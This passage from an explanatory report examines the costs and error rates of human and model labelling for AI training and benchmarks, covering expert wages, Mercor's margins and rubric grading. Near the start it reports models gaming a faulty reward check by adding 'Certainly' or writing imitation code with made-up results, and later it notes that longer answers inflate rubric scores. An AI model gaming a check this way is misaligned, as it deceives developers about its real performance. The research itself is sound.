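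Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the check accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to include it and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

The initial error rate did not predict how much damage the errors did. In one test, one check accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, while another accepted only those that were off in one direction. The second check made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, so a developer who compared the two by average error rate would have chosen the worse one.

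A few correct labels can limit the damage. When training would otherwise have stalled, using a perfect check for one training step in ten prevented most of the loss. Preventing a collapse required a perfect check every second step.

Plesner and colleagues also tried AI judges, whose mistakes are less random. The trained model's best score was 0.704 with a small judge, 0.871 with a larger one and 0.900 with real tests. Each result comes from a single training run. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers may not reveal this problem in advance. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that training with judges that had similar agreement scores could produce very different models.

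The best evidence on real human mistakes comes from Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). They checked 600 training examples, each pairing a question with a database query, and corrected errors in 372. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

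This allows a rough estimate of λ. Each of the 372 errors reduced accuracy by between 0.015 and 0.033 points. If one point is worth $10,000 to the developer, a wrong label costs about $150 to $325. If a point is worth $1,000, a wrong label costs $15 to $33. The estimate applies to a very small training set, and one error among a million labels would probably matter much less.

Zhu and Kang also dispute earlier findings that models can learn well from entirely wrong labels. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels in one dataset were correct. After these were removed, training on the remaining wrong labels gave scores 8 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones. The model itself had produced the wrong answers, so it could easily reproduce them and earned far more reward than with correct labels. Assisted raters who copy a model's mistakes could cause the same problem if the developer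 uses their labels to train that model.

The two studies disagree partly because they tested different errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so a problem that got a wrong result once usually got the right one the next time. In Zhu and Kang's study, a wrong answer stayed wrong throughout training.

The harm from wrong labels also depends on the trained model's existing knowledge. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that models with extensive earlier training in a subject were less affected by wrong labels. Llama models on mathematics and Qwen models on graph puzzles did clearly worse once half the labels were wrong.

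Wrong training labels therefore do little harm when the errors are mostly unrelated to the content of the items and more labels are easy to get. A developer can test for this by training one small model on a sample of the cheap labels and another on the same sample with its labels corrected. If the two perform about equally well on a trusted test, correcting the rest is probably a waste of money.

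### Errors in a test

In measurement, wrong reference labels hide differences between models. Suppose a test has yes-or-no questions, a share r of its reference labels are wrong at random, and a model's true accuracy is A. The model's measured accuracy is

A(1 − r) + (1 − A)r = r + A(1 − 2r),

so the gap between two models shrinks by the factor 1 − 2r.

If 10% of the reference labels are wrong, models that are 97% and 94% accurate score 87.6% and 85.2%, so the gap between them falls from 3 points to 2.4. Even a perfect model would score only 90%, an expected lead of 4.8 points at most over the weaker model. If the two models disagree on 7% of questions, an 80% chance of detecting the gap takes about 950 questions instead of 610. Each random error therefore again costs about four times as much as another reference label.

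Many of the mistakes recorded for strong models are errors in the reference labels. In this example, these label errors account for 78% of the answers marked wrong for the better model. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that wrong labels or bad questions caused most of the recorded errors on most of the older tests it checked.

A wrong reference label affects every model, so much of its effect cancels out when models are compared. For this reason, developers should not compare the reference error rate directly with the gap between two models. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) simulated a 15% error rate in a test about the efficiency of computer programs. Treating the errors as separate for each model made the gaps between models seem 1.8 to 3 times as variable as they were.

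Correcting the labels may not be enough to rank the best models. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, in which AI agents fix software bugs and automatic tests check their fixes. Neighbouring agents in the top ten were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, while stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing fixes.

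Applying the stricter tests reduced the group statistically tied with the leader from 23 agents to five. But it also reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs with different scores, and removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. Better labels would help a developer choose between the leading group and the rest, but choosing between neighbours would also require more tasks or repeated trials.

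Systematic errors in the reference labels can favour one model or conclusion, and a larger test won't fix this. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested how far researchers could change a study's conclusions by choosing the labelling model and its instructions. In 68.3% of cases with a real effect, at least one choice produced a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction.

A wrong reference label can also do more harm over time. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, points out that developers copy labels from old tests into new ones and into training data for reward models. Land used the answers of 114 models to flag suspicious labels. About 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. At $40 a check, finding one such item would cost about $49 among the flagged items and $1,333 among the others.

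### Rare, grave errors

Assigning the same cost to every error works only if different protocols make similar kinds of errors, because a protocol can make fewer errors overall but more of the dangerous ones. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates small disagreements between neighbouring categories from deeper misunderstandings, which are much riskier for whoever uses the labels.

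Suppose an ordinary mistake costs $10 and a grave one $50,000. One protocol is wrong on 4% of items, and 1% of its mistakes are grave, so its average mistake costs about $510 and its expected cost of errors is about $20 per label. A second protocol is wrong on 3% of items, but 5% of its mistakes are grave, so its expected cost of errors is about $75 per label. Using the first protocol's average of $510 per mistake for both would put the second protocol's cost at about $15 per label and make it seem like the better choice.

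Assigning grave errors a separate cost would fix this calculation, but that cost is often very uncertain. The errors may also harm a patient, while the developer keeps the savings from cheaper labels. A small chance of disaster can have the same expected cost as a modest certain expense, so expected cost is a poor guide for a company that might not survive the disaster.

A safer approach is to set a separate limit on grave errors, then choose the protocol with the lowest c + λe among those that meet it. If reviewers may miss at most 10% of dangerous replies, non-experts who miss 30% fail however cheap they are. The developer then has to pay for experts or find another way to catch those replies.

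An ordinary audit is an expensive way to check such a limit. Zhu and Kang found no mistakes in 100 random checks of an AI judge, but could conclude only that its error rate was probably below 3%. Finding no errors in n random checks gives an upper limit of about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 accepted replies is dangerous would therefore take about 3,000 expert checks, or $120,000 at $40 each. If even one of those replies were dangerous, more checks would be needed.

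Planting dangerous replies among the ordinary ones is much cheaper. If the raters catch all 60 planted replies, they probably miss fewer than 5% of such cases. When one reply in 500 is dangerous, a miss rate below 5% means they accept fewer than one dangerous reply per 10,000 items. If an expert needs an hour to write each planted reply, the test costs about $7,600, including the non-experts' ratings. But the result applies to real replies only if the planted ones are just as hard to spot, so the developer should base them on mistakes that models have made.

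## Prices, wages and what developers have adopted

The worked example uses a rate of $120 an hour for an expert's time. In late 2026, advertised pay for specialists who train and test AI models ranges from under $20 to $400 an hour, and the buyer also pays the supplier's margin.

### What experts earn

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that recruiters were offering $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to condensed matter physicists and up to $120 to software engineers. Most of the work pays far less. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, which collects adverts from the main platforms, put the median of 3,262 advertised rates at $50 an hour on December 5, 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150.

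Pay also depends heavily on the platform. The next table, from AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, lists median rates by platform.

| Field | Lowest-paying platform | Highest-paying platform | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 | 15 |
| Law | $20 | $141 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 | 17 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 | 18 |

Platforms hire in different countries, which explains part of the gap. Even among roles open to US residents, the median for law, medicine and finance together ranged from $24 to $300 across platforms. The cheaper platforms may be recruiting less specialised people, so a developer can't assume that these platforms sell the same expertise for less.

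Some experts earn a fee per task instead. Mercor's *Civil Rights Attorney* listing offers $1,750 to $2,150 for building a realistic set of case files, memos and emails. At $400 an hour, that would pay for about five hours.

### From the wage to the buyer's price

Mercor recruits professionals and sells their work to AI developers. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to company financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a Chinese summary of the same report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026).

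If contractors receive a share s of what the buyer pays, then

buyer's price = wage/s = wage/(2/3) = 1.5 × wage.

The buyer therefore pays about 50% more than the wage. Mercor puts its average contracted rate at $90 an hour, which implies a price of about $135. A lawyer paid $400 an hour would cost the developer about $600. The hourly price of $120 in the worked example corresponds to a wage of $80, slightly below Mercor's average.

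These figures are roughly consistent. Mercor's revenue in June was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and two-thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) puts payments to contractors at more than $4 million a day in August, when the company had probably grown further.

The 50% figure is an average across everything Mercor sells, and a single project could have a very different margin. It also leaves out the cost of the developer's own staff, who write instructions and check the work delivered.

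Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If contractors' pay were its only direct cost, the price of an hour of expert time would rise from 1.37 times the wage in 2025 to 2.27 times in 2030, when a developer would pay about $205 for an hour that earns the contractor $90. But some of the forecast increase in margin may come from selling other products, which would not make expert time more expensive.

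### What a model charges for the same reading

In *JHealthBench-L*, the Japanese medical benchmark, the second grading model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, made 30,780 short judgements for only $28.70, or about a tenth of a cent each. *JHealthBench-L* used a half-price service for jobs that can wait. At the ordinary rate, the tokens would have cost about 95 cents per million on average, mostly for reading.

If a model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000 to review a long professional document, the review costs about 10 cents at the Gemini rate and $3.78 at GPT-5.2 Pro's prices. A first expert review for GDPval took 109 minutes, which would cost about $245 at $135 an hour.

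The price gap between a model and an expert can close when the model has to process the same material hundreds of times. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce published AI research. Its model grader checked hundreds of requirements for each attempt, one at a time, using about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. This cost $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini. The same tokens would cost about $50 at the ordinary Gemini rate but nearly $1,400 at GPT-5.2 Pro's prices. Starace and colleagues estimated that an expert's grading would cost $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour, so GPT-5.2 Pro would cost more than the expert.

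### How AI feedback began

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human judgements about harmful answers with a model's. The model being trained first criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a list of written principles, and Anthropic trained it on the rewritten versions. A model then used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and Anthropic trained the reward model on those choices. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

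Saving money was at most part of the purpose. Anthropic wanted supervision that could keep up with more capable models, less evasive answers, and rules that people could read. It also wanted to be able to change the model's objectives without collecting new human labels, which saves time as well as wages.

In 2023, Google researchers compared models trained on AI feedback with models trained on human feedback, and people liked their summaries about equally. The researchers estimated that a preference label cost about 6 cents from GPT-4 and, based on the list price of Google's own labelling service, 67 cents from a person. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and used about 1,800 tokens in total. At the Gemini rate, those tokens now cost less than a fifth of a cent, so the price of an AI label of this kind has fallen more than 30-fold in three years.

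Human labels were becoming more expensive over the same period. In August 2024, *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (Goldman, 2024) reported that labelling costs at CareYaya, a company building an AI trainer for dementia caregivers, had risen 40% in a year because it needed gerontologists and other specialists. CareYaya was trying to reduce these costs by enlisting healthcare students and college professors. This is a clear case of a developer choosing cheaper raters, but CareYaya is tiny compared with the leading laboratories.

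### What the leading developers have said

OpenAI has been the most explicit about cost. Starace and colleagues at OpenAI found that experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at reproducing a paper. They concluded that the test was practical only with automatic grading, and called the model grader far cheaper and faster than an expert. For GDPval, however, OpenAI kept human experts as the main graders because its automated grader was less reliable.

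The other companies have given different reasons, or none:

- Anthropic said in January 2026 that Claude ranks possible answers as part of producing training data from its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.
- Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes using the model to help control the quality of its own training data, and mentions both efficiency and finer checks.
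- Meta said when it released Llama 4 in 2025 that it had used Llama models to identify easy training examples. It then removed more than half of the data to concentrate on harder ones.

All of these statements describe a model doing some of the judging. None gives the cost of the human labels the model replaced, or shows that it replaced any. The evidence that developers routinely give their raters AI help is even weaker. OpenAI's work on critics and Google DeepMind's fact-checking study were experiments, and they don't show that either company adopted the method it tested.

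Developers also change suppliers for reasons unrelated to the price of a label. Mercor lost Meta's business after a data breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Someone who knew only that Meta had stopped buying from Mercor, which supplies experts, might wrongly conclude that models had taken over the work.

### Writing the criteria once

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use models to judge answers, yet The Information lists all three among the top customers of Mercor, which supplies human experts. Rubrics help explain why they use both. A rubric lists the criteria for judging answers to a particular task. Experts write it once, and a model can then apply it to any number of answers.

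HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, contains 5,000 conversations, and answers are graded against a list of criteria. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion describes something an answer should or should not do and carries positive or negative points. Criteria for the reply about the two medicines might award points for asking about kidney disease and subtract them for recommending a dangerous dose. The 3,474 conversations used in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) had a median of 12 criteria. At about a tenth of a cent per judgement, applying 12 criteria to each of 5,000 answers would cost about $56. If a physician took one minute per judgement, the same job would take 1,000 hours and cost $135,000 at Mercor's average price.

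The rubrics for *PaperBench* are much longer, with 8,316 requirements for 20 papers. Two engineers drafted each rubric and revised it with one of the paper's authors, which took many tens of hours.

Let R be the cost of writing a rubric, g the cost of having a model grade one answer with it, and n the number of answers. The cost per graded answer is

R/n + g.

For *JHealthBench-L*, physicians received about 11,000 yen (roughly $72 at 150 yen to the dollar) per case for an hour of writing and reviewing. Grading an answer on 18 criteria with Gemini cost about 1.7 cents. For *PaperBench*, the table uses an assumed 60 hours of work per rubric at $100 an hour, plus $66 for each grading.

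| Answers graded per rubric | *JHealthBench-L* | *PaperBench* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $72.02 | $6,066 |
| 10 | $7.22 | $666 |
| 100 | $0.74 | $126 |
| 1,000 | $0.09 | $72 |
| 10,000 | $0.02 | $67 |

If an expert could grade an answer directly for h, writing a rubric would pay for itself after R/(h − g) answers. A physician who needed four minutes per answer at the same hourly rate would cost $4.80, so the medical rubric breaks even after about 15 answers. The *PaperBench* rubric breaks even after six attempts at $1,200 each. The 12-hour figure is probably for an expert who already has a rubric, so the true number of attempts may be lower.

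Grading soon becomes the larger cost for *PaperBench*. Starace and colleagues tried merging the detailed requirements into broader ones, which made grading one example ten times cheaper with only slightly worse results, but it worked badly in some cases. Checking only the code, without running it, cut the cost from $66 to about $10, but for one model the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the scores from full grading.

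### How well models apply a rubric

On HealthBench, OpenAI's original grader, GPT-4.1, matched physicians' labels with a macro F1 of 0.709, slightly above the physicians' own score of 0.672. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the GPT-4.1 test on about a tenth of the data and got 0.707.

For *PaperBench*, Starace and colleagues compared models with human graders on five partial reproductions of papers.

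| Grader | Accuracy per requirement | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | $120 |
| o3-mini | 83% | $66 |
| o1 | 84% | $830 |
| Human expert | Reference | $1,200, estimated |

All these models are now old, but their prices show why a developer shouldn't always buy the most accurate grader. An average rubric has 416 requirements, so o3-mini costs about 16 cents per requirement and the expert $2.88. If the expert is always right, hiring one instead of using o3-mini is worthwhile only when a wrong verdict on one requirement costs more than about $16. Moving from o3-mini to o1 adds $1.84 per requirement for one extra point of accuracy, so it is worthwhile only when a wrong verdict costs more than about $184.

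Average agreement can hide important weaknesses. In *MeditronFO*, two model judges checked medical training examples that a clinician had also audited, and found only three of six factual errors and one of four invented claims. These counts are small, but missing half the factual errors in a medical dataset would be serious.

A flaw in the rubric can do more harm than an occasional grading mistake because it affects every answer. For example, longer answers can meet more criteria without being more useful. In *MeditronFO*, the larger Apertus model scored 9.9 points higher on HealthBench after extra medical training, but adjusting for length reduced the gain to 4.6 points. A more accurate grader would not remove the advantage of longer answers, because it comes from the criteria themselves.

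Careful expert work on a rubric becomes more valuable as the rubric is used to grade more answers. Suppose a second physician charges $72 to check a rubric and has a 5% chance of finding a flaw that would make every grade wrong. With 10 answers, the check is worthwhile if a wrong grade costs more than $144, and with 10,000 answers that threshold falls to about 14 cents. A developer could therefore sensibly pay more for each expert hour while letting a model produce almost all the labels.

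### Can models write the rubrics too?

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, tested this on software that writes notes from medical appointments. Clinicians looked at several notes for each case, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric. The rubric passed only if the best note scored higher than the worst in every comparison across three rounds of model grading.

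Of the 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed, and the final set used 1,646 of those. A developer that pays for every draft pays for almost two for each one that passes.

A model wrote rubrics at roughly a thousandth of the clinicians' cost. Shah and colleagues compared the rankings that different rubrics produced for the same notes, using Kendall's tau, on which 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. In the first four of seven experiments, the rankings from clinicians' rubrics were closer to each other than to those from the model's rubrics. In later experiments, tau was 0.42 to 0.46 between the model's rankings and the clinicians', compared with 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians.

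The model's rubrics had improved, but the notes had also changed, with the median score rising from 84% to about 95%. Many notes were therefore nearly tied, and clinicians agreed less than before on how to rank them. The model may have caught up partly because it had become harder to distinguish good rubrics from bad ones with these notes. Shah and colleagues recommend using model-written rubrics to cover more cases while clinicians continue to write some as a check.

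The model did worse with research papers. Starace and colleagues found that o1 was very good at summarising papers but could not reliably write a whole rubric, and that people found its long drafts hard to check. A compromise is to have experts correct a model's draft, as physicians did in *ClinAlign* (2026). This is still assisted review, so the experts may overlook what the model left out.

### Are models replacing the experts?

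A model can apply a medical rubric for less than two cents per answer, so on price alone, models should be taking over. The leading developers already let models judge at least some of their training data. Some human work is also insecure. In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a writer using the name Katya describes joining a Mercor project with several hundred people. It stopped without warning two days later, and Mercor cancelled it soon afterwards. The article does not establish that a model took over the work.

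However, makers of foundation models paid Mercor about $560 million in the first half of 2026. Sacra, a private research firm, estimates that Mercor's total revenue had reached a rate of $3 billion a year by the end of October. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. Foody runs Mercor and has an interest in this being true, but Mercor's own tests provide some support. In late 2026, the best model passed only 27.4% of the tasks in a legal benchmark that attorneys built, so lawyers still have many mistakes to find.

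On Katya's first project, she and her colleagues wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria, and each task took hours. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on such criteria because most professional work has no automatic test like those for computer code. A developer that needs a way to score legal memos has no existing cost to cut, so its motive is different from saving on labels.

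The two trends are compatible because one concerns the number of labels and the other concerns spending on experts. For *JHealthBench-L*, physicians worked about 80 hours, while the main model grader made about 280,000 calls. Models produced nearly all the labels, but the physicians cost far more than the computing. The rise in spending at Mercor fits this kind of shift better than it fits experts disappearing.

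The evidence for the shift is still indirect. Mercor may have taken customers from rivals such as Scale AI and Surge AI, so the whole market may have grown more slowly than Mercor did. Its published revenue figures also don't separate writing rubrics from other work, such as grading answers. Katya's next Mercor project was to grade chatbot conversations against set criteria, so people still do some of the routine judging.

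The demand may not last. Mercor expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to other businesses. In July it bought Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise tasks. Some researchers expect such environments to replace some human feedback, although somebody still has to decide what counts as doing the task well.

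### The missing figures

To calculate c + λe for a developer's own labels, an outsider would need the rater hours, the hourly price and the residual error for the same job. The public accounts each leave something out:

- GDPval's includes measured review times and agreement between experts, but values the time at median US wages, not at what OpenAI paid.
- *PaperBench* reports the model's cost and accuracy, but its figure for expert grading rests on an assumed wage and an assumed 12 hours.
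- Mercor's documents reveal the supplier's revenue and the contractors' share, with nothing about how many of the labels were wrong.

*JHealthBench-L* comes closer, reporting physician hours, pay and computing costs together, but it is a research project with 80 physician-written cases. The developers' statements described here give none of these figures for the much larger sets of labels that train commercial models. If one of these companies moves work from experts to a model, outsiders therefore can't tell whether it is getting equally reliable labels for less money or accepting more errors to save money.
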